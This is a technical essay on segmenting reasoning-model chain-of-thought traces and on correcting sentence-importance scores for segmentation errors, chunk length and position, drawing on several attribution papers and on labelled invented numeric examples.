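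Sentence 22 has the opposite problem, because it puts three computations in one unit: 16² = 256, 16³ = 4096 and 16⁴ = 65536. Sentence 23 uses 65536, sentence 24 uses 4096 and sentence 25 uses 256. A single importance score for sentence 22 combines the importance of all three results. Scores for its effect on each of the next three sentences would partly separate them.

The number of results per unit also varies. The model first recalls the values of 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ in separate sentences (37 and 38), but later checks both in sentence 61.

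Sentence 39 of the trace about page numbers is a more serious example. It contains the model's counts of the digit 4 in the units, tens and hundreds places, and their total, so it combines the miscount behind the wrong answer with two correct counts. As Bogdan and colleagues print it, the sentence continues past a full stop. Keeping sentence 39 lowers the probability of sentence 83, which rechecks the hundreds place, by 0.22. That effect could come from the hundreds count or from the total, and the score doesn't show which.

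These cuts cast little doubt on the high score of sentence 13, which is a complete statement of a plan. They cast more doubt on the low counterfactual importance of computation sentences. Bogdan and colleagues' explanation, that the plan largely determines the calculation, is plausible, but splitting a calculation into several units may also have lowered each unit's score by dividing the effect among them.

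An analyst could test this with little compute. Merging neighbouring units takes no new rollouts, because the answer distributions at the outer boundaries already exist. For example, the resampling importance of sentences 28 to 32 as one unit is $D(P_{27}\,\|\,P_{32})$. Splitting sentence 22 into its three results takes 100 new rollouts at each of two new boundaries.

### Removing neighbours together

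A trace can have hundreds of boundaries, and an analyst can use deletion to find the ones most worth reading. The method is to delete two neighbouring units, $a$ and $b$, first separately and then together. Each time, the analyst measures how far the mean log probability of a later unit falls. The joint effect minus the two single effects is the remainder:

$$R(a,b)=L(a,b)-L(a)-L(b)$$

If the two units' effects are additive, the remainder is zero. A large remainder, positive or negative, means that one unit's effect depends on whether the other is present, as expected for two halves of a calculation.

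The remainder is closely related to an interaction term, $\delta z_a z_b$, that Wei and colleagues leave out of AttriCoT's linear equation. This term counts only when both units are present. Adding it makes the single effects $\beta_a+\delta$ and $\beta_b+\delta$ and the joint effect $\beta_a+\beta_b+\delta$, so the remainder is $-\delta$.

The following numbers are constructed to show the main patterns. They are not measurements.

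| Neighbouring units | Remove first | Remove second | Remove both | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So, the number is:" and the sum | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.35 |
| "x is 3." and "y is 4.", before "x + y = 7" | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.95 | −0.55 |
| A result and a sentence that repeats it | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.20 | +1.05 |
| Two unrelated remarks | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.52 | +0.02 |

Removing the sum alone does more damage than removing both the sum and its introduction, because the introduction then leads into the wrong text. The negative remainder correctly indicates a bad cut.

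The values of $x$ and $y$ have an even larger negative remainder, although they are separate facts in separate sentences. The later sum depends on both. Deleting either one makes the sum hard to predict, and deleting the other as well makes it only slightly harder. Merging the two sentences would hide which fact mattered.

Redundancy produces a large positive remainder because the single effects are small and the joint effect is large. Sentences 32 and 33 of the base-16 trace, which both contain 419,430, would probably show this pattern. The boundary between them is still reasonable, since sentence 32 finishes the addition and sentence 33 states its result. An analyst may want to merge them anyway because they repeat the same number.

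One can check for redundancy by removing only the repeated number from both units. If the later text becomes about as unlikely as it did when both units were removed, the shared number explains the remainder. Repetition and a bad cut can occur together in a running total. Sentence 30 starts with the result of sentence 29, so the model can recover that result without sentence 29, but the cut between them still splits one addition.

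The analyst can therefore use the test to find boundaries worth reading, but not to decide what to do with them. No natural cut-off separates large remainders from small ones, because few effects in a language model add up exactly. The analyst can instead rank all the neighbouring pairs in a trace by remainder and read those with the largest positive and negative values. It also helps to measure the effect on units a little further on, because deleting text can disturb the unit right after it for reasons unrelated to the text's meaning.

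In a trace of 100 units, the test takes 99 deletions on top of the 100 needed for single scores. AttriCoT-2x has about the same budget, but on average only two of its random pairs would be neighbours. An analyst worried about bad cuts would learn more by deleting neighbouring pairs.

The test doesn't work with signed changes from rollouts. If $P_0$, $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the answer distributions before, between and after the two units, then

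$$(P_1-P_0)+(P_2-P_1)=P_2-P_0$$

The two single changes always add up to the joint change, so the remainder is zero however bad the cut is. KL divergences leave a remainder, but it can come from the shape of the measure or from two shifts that cancel.

### A splitter that didn't match the prompt

A splitter can also fail for most of one model's traces and hardly any of another's. Cochran (2026) documents a case in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, a preregistered study that tests Zhao's claim that a model is more likely to be right if its uncertainty about the answer falls at every step. Like the rollout methods, the study samples continuations at step boundaries. It takes five at each boundary and computes the entropy of their answers, but doesn't score the importance of steps.

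The prompt included the instruction "Put each reasoning step on its own line," but the splitter cut only at blank lines. When a model took the instruction literally and used single line breaks, the splitter treated its whole solution as one step.

The plan excluded any problem with fewer than two steps from which the software could extract an answer. These are the exclusion rates for four models on the complete GSM8K and MATH-500 test sets:

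| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 14.0% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Mistral accounts for about 87% of the 262 exclusions. To find the cause, Cochran traced 100 of Mistral's GSM8K problems. The plan's rule excluded 14 of them, and 13 of those had fewer than two units when split at blank lines. When Cochran split at every line break instead, all 14 had at least two units.

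The solutions that were not excluded also had much larger steps than the prompt had asked for. In the traced runs, Mistral's median solution had 2 units under the blank-line rule and 8 under the line-break rule. For the Qwen model, the medians were 7 and 25.

These larger steps probably affected one of the reported comparisons. On GSM8K, uncertainty fell at every step, within a small tolerance, in 69.3% of Mistral's solutions and 56.3% of Qwen's. But the median Mistral solution had three measured points, which leaves two chances for uncertainty to rise, while the median Qwen solution had five points and four chances. Cochran concludes that the two percentages aren't comparable. Comparing correct and incorrect answers within a model is less affected, because the same rule applies to both.

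The study also capped each solution at eight units and put everything after the seventh boundary into the last one. Depending on the length limit, 46% to 56% of the Qwen model's MATH-500 solutions had at least eight units before the cap. The longest had 55, so its last unit would combine 48 of the original units.

Zhao's original study split text differently, at markers such as "Step 1:", or at blank lines or sentences if there were no markers. Cochran reports that Zhao excluded no steps in a sample of 300 problems, but Zhao's rule could still produce very different units for models that number their steps and models that don't. Cutting at every line break isn't clearly right either, since some of the Qwen model's 25 units may be single lines of a longer equation. Cochran planned an analysis to compare the rules but hasn't run it, so the splitter's effect on the main results is unknown.

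Preregistration prevented Cochran from choosing a splitter to suit the results, but it didn't reveal that the splitter didn't match the prompt. Reading a few solutions from each model beforehand probably would have, because the splitter divided half of Mistral's traced solutions into no more than two units.

Cochran also found that in 65 of 67 complete solutions from the traced runs, the continuations after the last unit contained no answer because the model had already given it. The last usable measurement therefore came before the unit that states the answer. An analyst who scores a trace with rollouts can avoid this by using the answer in the trace as the result after the last unit.

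### When tokens merge at a removed unit

Deleting a unit can change the tokens where the remaining text joins, even if the unit's boundaries were well placed. A tokenizer groups characters according to their neighbours, and the deletion puts new characters side by side. For example, many tokenizers have a single token for a full stop followed by a blank line, but use separate tokens for the full stop and the line breaks in other contexts.

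Wei and colleagues had trouble matching tokens when they adapted the masking method from *Thought Anchors*. That method compares predictions token by token, so the software has to match every token with its counterpart. The original code searched for a run of identical tokens after the deleted unit, but they found that this often failed because characters near the deletion, such as line breaks, had merged with their neighbours. They don't report how often it failed.

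Their version finds the later unit's tokens in both texts, then moves through the two lists together and pairs matching tokens. This works even if the first few tokens differ. Anyone who reuses the original code should check for failed matches, since missing comparisons may be more common for short units or particular layouts.

AttriCoT's own scores don't need this matching because they average the log probability over all the later unit's tokens. They can still change slightly if the number of tokens changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit has ten tokens with a total log probability of −3.0, or −0.30 on average. If its first token is a nearly certain line break that merges into the preceding text, the same total is divided by nine and the average becomes −0.33. The deleted unit then gets a score of 0.03, about the average influence between units for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on GPQA,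 even though the model's predictions for the rest of the text haven't changed. This error mainly affects the unit right after the deletion, and comparing that unit's token count before and after will usually reveal it.

The position of spaces and blank lines matters for the same reason. The package on PyPI puts the space between two sentences at the start of the second, because tokenizers usually join a space to the word that follows. Each separator then belongs to one unit, so deleting a unit also removes one separator. If separators belong to no unit, deleting a paragraph leaves two blank lines in a row, which the model may rarely have seen.

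To find each sentence's tokens, the package adds one sentence at a time to the text, retokenizes it and counts the new tokens. This is safer than tokenizing each sentence separately. The count can still be off by one if characters merge across a boundary, so the result is worth comparing with a tokenization of the complete trace.

### Checking a splitter before scoring

The following procedure catches most of these failures and needs no rollouts or forward passes.

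1. Replace mathematics and code with placeholders. Start with code blocks and continue with display formulas, inline formulas, decimals, abbreviations and list numbers. Each placeholder should be a label such as `MATH17` that doesn't occur anywhere in the trace. Dollar signs need care because they also mark prices. In `One costs $3.50. Two cost $7.`, a simple search for formulas takes everything between the dollar signs and hides the end of the first sentence. Rejecting any match with a space just before the closing dollar sign avoids this. If a formula or code block never closes, flag the trace for reading, because a placeholder that runs to the end could hide hundreds of boundaries.

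2. Split the remaining text. A formula sometimes has the sentence's full stop inside its delimiters, so the splitter should treat its placeholder as the end of a sentence. It should also join a line that ends in a colon to the next line. In the base-16 transcript this joins four pairs and reduces the 74 units to 70. Fix these rules before computing any scores, so that the scores can't influence the choice.

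3. Put the original text back. Record the start and end of each unit as character positions in the untouched trace. Later steps can then find the unit's tokens without searching for its text, which may occur more than once.

4. Join the pieces and compare them with the original, including every space and line break. Any difference means that the splitter lost or changed some text. Passing this check doesn't mean that the boundaries are good, since `It weighs 3.` and `5 kg.` also join up correctly.

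5. Look at the shortest and longest units. The shortest will include stray list numbers and abbreviations. In the base-16 trace they would also include "So, the number is:", alongside harmless sentences such as "Hmm, let's see." The longest will include code and equations that the splitter failed to separate. Sentence 22 is of ordinary length, so this check would miss it, but it is the only one of the 74 sentences with more than one equals sign. Counting equals signs is therefore a useful extra check, as is looking for units with an odd number of formula or code delimiters.

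6. Read a random sample of boundaries with the text on both sides, separately for each model and type of problem. If 100 boundaries contain no bad cut, the true rate is probably below 3%, which still allows about four bad cuts in a trace of 144 sentences. After scoring, read the boundaries around the highest-ranked units as well, because a bad cut there is the most likely to change the conclusion. Report the median number of units and the number of excluded traces for each model, so that readers can spot a mismatch like the one in Cochran's study.

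## Correcting importance scores for the length of a chunk

A splitter that groups text by purpose may put a five-word remark in one chunk and a 300-token derivation in the next. The derivation will usually get the higher importance score, partly because it contains more text. An analyst who ranks chunks of unequal length has to decide whether and how to correct for this.

### Why long chunks tend to score higher

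For rollout scores, the tendency follows from the chain rule of information. Take two neighbouring sentences, $U$ and $V$, and let $P_0$, $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the answer distributions before $U$, between the two and after $V$. The entropy $H$ of an answer distribution measures how uncertain the final answer $A$ still is. The model could have written many different sentences, so $P_1$ and $P_2$ vary from one rollout to another, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over them. Each sentence's expected information about the answer is the average fall in uncertainty across it:

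$$I(A;U)=H(P_0)-\mathbb{E}[H(P_1)], \qquad I(A;V\mid U)=\mathbb{E}[H(P_1)]-\mathbb{E}[H(P_2)]$$

When the two are added, the middle term cancels and leaves the fall across the whole chunk:

$$I(A;U)+I(A;V\mid U)=H(P_0)-\mathbb{E}[H(P_2)]=I(A;U,V)$$

Each term on the left is also an average KL divergence of the distribution after the sentence from the distribution before it, so neither term can be negative. The merged chunk's expected information is therefore the sum of its parts' contributions, taken in order, and is never less than either contribution.

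In a made-up example, two answers start at 50–50. The first sentence moves them to 80–20 in favour of one or the other. The second then moves them to 95–5 two times out of three and back to 50–50 otherwise. On average, the first sentence provides 0.193 nats of information about the answer and the second provides 0.137. The merged chunk provides 0.330, their sum.

The rule holds for expected scores but not for every trace. In a third of these traces, the answers return to 50–50, so the merged chunk scores zero even though both sentences shifted the answers. The rule also depends on the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence, and resampling importance as defined earlier uses the opposite order. In that order, the merged chunk's expected score is still at least as high as the first sentence's, but in extreme cases it can be lower than the second's.

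The same cancellation works over a whole trace. If the answer is certain by the end, the expected contributions of all the units add up to the entropy at the start, however the analyst splits the text. For two equally likely answers, that entropy is 0.69, so the average contribution is 0.007 with 100 units and 0.07 with ten.

Attention weights and absolute gradient values can't be negative, so their sum never falls when a chunk gets longer. A deletion score can fall, because removing an equation together with its introduction can do less damage than removing the equation alone. Longer deletions still usually do more damage, because they remove more facts and intermediate results.

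### Target length and source length

A score for the effect of one unit on another involves the lengths of both units. Wei and colleagues correct for the target's length by averaging over its tokens, but AttriCoT's equation includes the source only as present or absent. Removing a seven-token source and removing a 300-token source each count as one deletion, and they do not divide the score by the amount of text removed. The version of the masking method they compare it with also corrects only for the target's length.

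*A\*-Thought* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shortens traces by searching for a small set of useful steps, and it rates each step with GPT-2, a small and old language model. The rating is a fraction that corrects for the step's length only in the numerator. The numerator is the attention from the question and the solution to the step, divided by the length of the step and the length of the text attending to it. The denominator is the negative log probability of the question and the solution after the step, averaged over their own lengths. A longer step can therefore raise its rating by making the solution more predictable, which lowers the denominator, while dividing by the step's length lowers the numerator. The formula doesn't determine which effect is larger.

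Averaging over the target has its own length effect. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, studied methods that choose training examples by their average log probability. Across traces from four reasoning models, longer steps consistently had higher averages. They attribute this to the first token of a step, which is often improbable because the model could have gone in several directions. In a longer step, more predictable tokens follow the first one and dilute its effect on the average.

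Two of the example steps begin with "But again". The eight-token step has an average log probability of −2.15, and the 67-token step has −0.41. Leaving out the first token changes the averages to about −1.51 and −0.33, which closes only a third of the gap. The second token in the short step is also improbable, so averaging dilutes the effect of more than one token.

These are levels of log probability, whereas AttriCoT measures the change when a source is removed. A first token that is equally improbable with and without the source therefore doesn't affect the score. But if removing the source mainly affects the model's choice of what to do next, averaging over a longer target still dilutes the effect. Suppose removing a plan lowers the log probability of the target's first token by 2 and leaves the other tokens unchanged. The plan then scores 0.25 for an eight-token target and 0.03 for a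 67-token target. An analyst who suspects this can score the first few tokens of each target separately from the rest.

### Removing equal amounts of text

Source length also affects the perturbation curves that Wei and colleagues use to compare rankings. Their test removes up to a fifth of the earlier units by count, so it removes more text when a ranking favours long units. Suppose 20 of 100 earlier units have 100 tokens each and the other 80 have 20 tokens each. Removing a fifth of the units deletes 2,000 of the 3,600 tokens (56%) if the ranking puts the long units first, but only 400 (11%) if it puts 20 short ones first. A larger fall in log probability under the first ranking could come entirely from the extra deleted text.

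This is an inference about the test, not a measured flaw in the published results. It is less likely to explain AttriCoT's lead over the masking method, because neither score is divided by source length. It could explain more of the lead over rankings from prompted language models, which may have no comparable bias toward long units. Merging paragraphs in traces with more than 100 paragraphs also makes the lengths somewhat more even.

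The analyst can correct for this by removing the same number of tokens under each ranking. They set limits of, say, 5%, 10% and 20% of the earlier tokens and remove units in ranked order until the next one would exceed the limit. The totals will differ slightly between rankings, so it helps to record the exact number of tokens removed and interpolate between neighbouring points on the curve. A random ranking with the same limits gives a baseline for the damage done by removing that much text.

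A removal test favours rankings by total effect if it limits the number of units removed, and rankings by effect per token if it limits the number of tokens. Suppose removing one 100-token unit lowers the measured outcome by 1.0, removing each of ten 10-token units lowers it by 0.2, and the effects add up. If the test removes one unit, the long one has the largest effect. If it removes 100 tokens, the ten short units together have twice the effect of the long one. When an analyst validates per-token scores with a token budget, the choice of test therefore partly determines the result, so the analyst should report the curves for both unit and token budgets.

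### Sum or mean

When a method scores every token, the analyst has to pool the scores for each chunk. Suppose a short chunk has ten tokens that each receive attention of 0.01, and a long chunk has forty tokens that each receive 0.005.

| Pooling rule | Ten-token chunk | Forty-token chunk | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.10 | 0.20 | Forty-token chunk |
| Sum divided by the square root of length | 0.032 | 0.032 | Tie |
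| Mean | 0.010 | 0.005 | Ten-token chunk |

The sum measures the total attention a chunk receives, and the mean measures its attention per token. If a model spread its attention evenly over 4,000 tokens, every token would get 0.00025. The sum would then rank chunks only by length, while the mean would give them all the same score. A high attention sum is therefore weak evidence that a chunk is special unless the analyst also knows its length.

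The same choice arises when an analyst pools whole units. Wei and colleagues use two measures of how much a piece of output depends on the prompt. The first divides the sum of the prompt units' scores by the sum for all earlier units, and the second divides the average score of the prompt units by the average for all earlier units. If a prompt has five units and every earlier unit has equal influence, the prompt's share of the sum is 50% for the sixth unit of output and 5% for the ninety-sixth. The ratio of averages is 1 in both cases. Wei and colleagues found the same patterns with both measures, but less clearly with the sums.

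In *Precedent-Informed Reasoning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) score each segment by its mean attention, a rule taken from earlier work by Choi and colleagues on pruning redundant tokens. They take the attention from the marker that ends the model's reasoning to each token, and average it over the attention heads, the layers and the segment's tokens. They wanted to check that their method, which gives a model solved examples to imitate, shortens traces by removing redundant text. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the method raised the share of segments with high scores from 65% to 80% on school maths problems and from 18% to 40% on programming problems.

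The threshold for a "high" score isn't clear. The main text counts scores above the average as high, but the appendix gives the 80th percentile as the default. Applying that percentile within each trace would make about 20% of segments high every time, so the published shares must come from some other threshold. The averaging rule is clear, and it removes the advantage that long segments get from their length alone.

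A plain mean can hide one important token in a long chunk. If a forty-token chunk contains one token with attention of 0.10 and 39 with 0.001, its mean is about 0.0035. A ten-token chunk with 0.005 on every token ranks above it, although the long chunk contains the token with the most attention. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) found a related problem in data selection. In 500 long responses, 42% of the weight in a uniform average of log probabilities fell on connecting phrases and restatements, and 44% fell on mathematics and reasoning transitions. Scoring each step with only local context changed the shares to 19% and 71%. A token-by-token mean gives filler such as "Okay, so" the same weight as the result of a calculation, and long chunks often contain a lot of filler.

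### Segment strength and consistency

*Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* divides by the square root of length. Its splitter cuts a trace where a blank line precedes a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". It then uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each token $n$ raises or lowers the model's support for the correct answer. With $G_n$ for that value and $N$ for the number of tokens in a segment $S$, the two segment scores are

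$$\text{Strength}(S)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{n\in S}|G_n|, \qquad \text{Consistency}(S)=\frac{\left|\sum_{n\in S}G_n\right|}{\sum_{n\in S}|G_n|}$$

If four tokens have values of 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.2, the absolute values add up to 0.8 and the signed values to 0.2. The strength is 0.4 and the consistency is 0.25. If all four values were positive, the strength would still be 0.4, but the consistency would be 1. Strength ignores the sign because an attempt that points away from the correct answer may still help the model find it later.

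The method ranks segments by strength and keeps the strongest until they account for 70% of the trace's total strength. It then drops any segment with a consistency above 0.8, on the view that text whose tokens nearly all push in one direction is often shallow, such as a needless explanation of a finished answer.

The paper calls strength length-normalized, but the correction is only partial. For a segment of $N$ tokens, strength is the sum of absolute values divided by $\sqrt{N}$, which equals the mean absolute value multiplied by $\sqrt{N}$. If the tokens in two segments have the same average magnitude, a 400-token segment gets twice the strength of a 100-token one. Dividing by $\sqrt{N}$ would suit a sum of random positive and negative values, whose typical size grows with $\sqrt{N}$, but a sum of absolute values grows with $N$. Consistency also depends on length, since a one-token segment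 always scores 1 and longer segments are more likely to contain mixed signs.

The selected segments were longer, making up about 33% of the segments but 45% of the tokens. They were therefore about 1.7 times as long as the others on average, which would raise their strength by around 29% even if all tokens had the same magnitude. The paper's explanation is that unimportant segments often repeat earlier text or break off early. This explanation and the length effect may both be correct. The selected segments also had lower perplexity, meaning that the model gave their tokens higher probability. The first-token effect would account for some of that difference because the selected segments were longer.

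The main experiment trained models on complete traces but computed the training loss only on the selected segments. These are average accuracies, in per cent, over six benchmarks:

| Model | Full trace, greedy | Selected, greedy | Full trace, sampled | Selected, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.8 | 46.9 | 50.9 | 51.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.1 | 64.5 | 65.5 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.2 | 45.6 | 43.4 | 45.0 |
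| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30.4 | 33.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 |

Selected segments did better in all eight comparisons, and outputs from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, became 4.5% to 18% shorter. The sampled results, which are more reliable because they average several answers per problem, improved by 0.3 to 1.6 points. A few problems can change the greedy averages a lot. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, solving four more of the 30 AIME problems added 2.2 points to the greedy average, slightly more than the whole gain.

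The comparison with random segments is more informative about the scores. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on the selected segments gave 46.9% with greedy decoding and 51.7% with sampling, compared with 45.1% and 50.8% for randomly chosen ones. But the random baseline used about 33% of the segments, which would contain about 33% of the tokens on average. If the selected segments again held about 45% of the tokens, the baseline trained on less text, which could explain some of the difference. Choosing random segments until they reached the same number of tokens would have avoided this problem.

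The evidence on normalization is limited. The paper reports that direct sums performed comparably and that the normalized version was less biased towards long segments. Splitting on a broader list of transition words, including "But" and "Hmm" on their own, raised the average from 22.5 to 33.5 segments per trace. Greedy accuracy rose from 46.9% to 51.5%, while sampled accuracy fell slightly from 51.7% to 51.5%. These results don't show that the square root is better than a mean or some other power of length.

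### Comparing the corrections

The simplest correction is to divide each score by the number of tokens. This assumes that, other things being equal, a chunk's score grows in proportion to its length. The assumption suits attention sums but not rollout scores, which have a ceiling. Division can also rank very short units too high. With 100 rollouts, the chance level is about 0.01, so a five-token remark that scores at chance gets 0.002 per token. A 100-token calculation that scores 0.15 gets 0.0015 and ranks below it. Subtracting the chance level before dividing helps, as does leaving out units whose scores are too close to chance to rank.

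Dividing by tokens also penalizes mathematics compared with prose, because a long number or a formula may take many tokens to express one idea.

Regression estimates how scores grow with length instead of assuming that they grow in proportion to it. The analyst fits the scores of many chunks to their lengths and ranks each chunk by how far its score lies above or below the fitted line. The logarithm of length may be a better variable for this than raw length. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) rated how clearly various elements of reasoning appear in a trace, and found that longer traces contain more of them, with diminishing returns. The logarithm of length accounted for 58% of the variation among model traces, compared with 6% for raw length. Among human traces, the figures were 41% and 35%. These results are for whole traces, but the rollout scores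 of chunks should also show diminishing returns, because a chunk can't reduce uncertainty about the answer by more than the amount that remains.

Wang, Miao and colleagues used regression to correct their own length problem. They estimated the effect of the share of tokens that begin a step and subtracted it from each example's average log probability. Models trained on the examples selected this way gained an average of 9.08% in accuracy over the best earlier method of this kind, compared with 6.28% when the researchers ignored first tokens instead. Regression worked well partly because they knew the source of the bias. If $Z$ is the share of first tokens, the overall average is exactly $Z$ times the average for first tokens plus $1-Z$ times the average for the rest. A chunk's importance has no such exact relationship to its length. If long chunks contain the hard parts of the problem, regression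 will remove some of their real importance along with the length bias.

A third option is to compare each chunk with random stretches of the same length from the same trace. For a 120-token chunk, the analyst scores perhaps 100 other stretches of about 120 tokens and counts how many score at least as high. Suppose the chunk scores 0.30 and 15 of the stretches score at least that high, while a 20-token chunk scores 0.10 and only two of its stretches do. The shorter chunk is then more unusual for its length. The analyst doesn't have to assume how scores grow with length, because the random stretches show it directly.

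The extra compute needed for random stretches depends on the method. Attention and gradient methods need almost none because the token scores already exist. With deletion, each stretch takes another forward pass, but chunks of similar length can share a set, so five length bands with 50 stretches each need only 250 passes per trace. With rollouts, the analyst can use runs of whole sentences, since the answer distributions at their ends are already available for resampling importance. Whole sentences are also better for deletion, because cutting equations in half would make the random stretches look too important. Very long chunks remain a problem because a trace has few separate stretches of that length for comparison.

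Splitting the trace into equal blocks also avoids unequal lengths. Chegini and Feizi (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, do this when a large model chooses among continuations written by a small one. They first scored ordinary reasoning steps by average log probability, but this favoured longer steps even though averaging divides by length. They therefore compared blocks of equal length, set between 10 and 100 tokens in their main comparison. This works for choosing continuations, where a block only has to be comparable with the alternatives. For attribution, fixed blocks would cut through calculations, so they are more useful as controls than as units.

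I would use the random stretches when there is enough compute. Per-token scores are easier to compute, but they can replace a bias towards long chunks with a bias towards short ones, and a reader of the ranking may not notice.

### When a long derivation really matters more

One objection to all these corrections is that length may be part of what makes a chunk important. A model may write 300 tokens on the step that decides the problem and ten on a routine remark. The chain rule supports this objection, because the extra information in a longer chunk is real. If deleting the 300-token step makes the correct answer much less likely, the answer depends on that step even if its effect per token is small.

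The best measure depends on what the analyst wants to find. The total effect is the right measure for learning which part of a trace changed the answer most, and a long chunk can rightly rank first. The effect per token is more useful for finding passages worth reading closely, or for shortening a trace with as little damage as possible. A comparison with random stretches tests only whether a chunk matters more than its length would predict.

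A 300-token derivation may have the largest total effect in the trace but score no higher than other 300-token stretches. Its score is then no evidence that it is unusually important for its length, but the answer may still depend on the derivation. Reporting the total score, the token count and the comparison with equal-length stretches lets readers distinguish a chunk like this from one whose effect is large for its length.

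## Correcting importance scores for position in the trace

Two chunks of the same length can get very different scores because of where they are in the trace. A chunk near the start has more text after it to influence, while a chunk near the end may come after the model has settled on its answer. Whether position raises the scores of early or late chunks depends on the scoring method, so no single correction works for every method.

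### Rollouts after the answer has settled

By the chain rule from the previous section, later units can only reduce the uncertainty that remains. If two answers are equally likely at the start, the uncertainty falls from 0.69 to 0.33 when 90% of rollouts agree and to 0.10 when 98% agree. All the text after 98% agreement can therefore remove, on average, only about a seventh of the initial uncertainty.

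Bogdan and colleagues analyse only the sentences before the model converges, which they define as more than 98% of rollouts (at least 99 out of 100) giving the same answer. This keeps a long run of near-zero scores out of their averages, but it doesn't correct for the decline in scores before the cut-off. When 90% of rollouts agree, a sentence has less than half of the original uncertainty left to resolve.

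Sometimes a model is fairly likely to reach the correct answer from the start. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* measured how often rollouts from each step reached the correct answer. In 24% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses without thinking mode, and 61% with it, more than half of the rollouts from every step did so. In these responses, a step at any position has less room to change the chance of reaching the correct answer.

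Late steps can still strongly affect the answer. When Qwen3-1.7B answered incorrectly, the steps that stated the final answer were the type most likely to shift the outcome by more than 10 percentage points. The paper suggests that without thinking mode, the model often invents a wrong answer at the very end. Rollout scores are therefore low because the answer has already settled, and a late position is only a rough sign of that.

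Forced-answer importance tends to undervalue the start of the trace because it can miss a plan that the model has yet to carry out, as with sentence 13 of the base-16 trace. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* argues that deletion has a similar flaw, since removing a segment that interprets the question may change little if the later text that builds on it remains. When the paper selected segments by their direct gain in confidence, only 24% qualified on average. Training on this selection gave weak results, which the paper attributes to indirect contributions that the measure missed, including early work on understanding the question.

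### Adding or averaging influence on later units

A score for a unit's influence on later text has to combine its effects on each of the units that follow. In a trace of 144 sentences, the tenth sentence is followed by 134 others and the 140th by four. If every sentence had the same influence on each later one, adding up the effects would give the tenth sentence more than 30 times the score of the 140th, while averaging them would give both the same score.

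But influence usually fades with distance, and then the average is the misleading measure. Wei and colleagues first computed a plain average for each unit of reasoning:

$$I(u_i)=\frac{1}{T-i}\sum_{t=i+1}^{T}|\beta_{i,t}|$$

Here $\beta_{i,t}$ is AttriCoT's score for the influence of $u_i$ on $u_t$, and $T$ is the total number of output units, including those in the final answer. If most of a unit's influence falls on the next few units, the sum grows little after them. The denominator keeps growing, so an early unit's influence is divided by a much larger number than a late unit's.

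Their correction gives nearby units more weight:

$$I_r(u_i)=\frac{1-r}{1-r^{T-i}}\sum_{d=1}^{T-i}r^{d-1}\,|\beta_{i,i+d}|$$

Each step further away multiplies the weight by $r$, a number between 0 and 1, and the fraction in front makes the weights add up to one. Wei and colleagues choose $r$ so that 90% of the weight falls within the average number of final-answer units. This means even the last reasoning unit has about enough text after it for a fair average.

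Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trace has 90 units of reasoning and 10 units of final answer, so $r$ is about 0.79. Each unit of reasoning has an influence of 0.8 on the next unit, and this influence halves with each unit after that.

| Unit | Later units | Sum | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 1.60 | 0.018 | 0.273 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.60 | 0.032 | 0.273 |
| 80 | 20 | 1.60 | 0.080 | 0.276 |
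| 90 | 10 | 1.60 | 0.160 | 0.303 |

All four units influence the text after them in the same way, but the plain average for unit 90 is nine times that for unit 10. Weighting reduces the difference to 11%.

The sum has no noticeable bias in this example because the influence fades so quickly, but AttriCoT's real scores also have a long tail. If we imitate that tail by adding a constant influence of 0.01 on every later unit, the sum rises to 2.50 for unit 10 and 1.70 for unit 90, so it now favours the early unit. The plain averages become 0.028 and 0.170, which favour the late one.

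In Wei and colleagues' results, the plain average rose steeply at the end of the trace for three of the four models, on most or all datasets. The weighted average removed this steep rise and was roughly flat through the middle of the trace. For R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, it fell at the end on every dataset. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, it fell at the end on the two maths datasets but rose on the other three. The rise on those three may be real, but an analyst who saw only the plain average would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the maths problems.

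The correction discards most of the information about long-range influence. With $r$ at 0.79, a plan in unit 5 that strongly affects unit 60 gets almost no credit for it. $r$ also differs between datasets and models because their final answers have different numbers of units. If the final answer in the example had five units instead of ten, $r$ would be about 0.63, and the weighted average for unit 10 would rise from 0.27 to 0.43 even though its influence had not changed. The shapes of the curves are therefore easier to compare across datasets and models than their heights.

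In one figure, Bogdan and colleagues avoid the bias towards early sentences that a sum creates, perhaps unintentionally. To choose 32 sentences from the page-number trace, they add each sentence's total influence on later sentences to the total influence it receives from earlier ones, so every score covers the same number of sentence pairs. But if influence is strongest between neighbours, this rule favours the middle of the trace, where sentences have close neighbours on both sides.

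### Attention: more competitors, shorter distances

In an appendix, Bogdan and colleagues describe two opposing effects of position on receiver-head scores, which average the attention a sentence gets from later ones. One is dilution, which occurs because a token's attention weights add up to one, so attention spreads more thinly as the trace gets longer. In their illustration, only two sentences attract heavy attention by sentence 20, and each gets 50% of the attention from the next few sentences. By sentence 100 there are ten such sentences, each getting 10%. Sentence 20 has an advantage over sentence 100 because its average includes the early period, when it had few competitors.

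The other effect, proximity, raises the average for late sentences. Sentences attend more to recent text, and a late sentence is close to all the text that follows it. In a trace of 120 sentences, sentence 100 is within 20 sentences of everything after it, while sentence 20 can be 100 sentences away.

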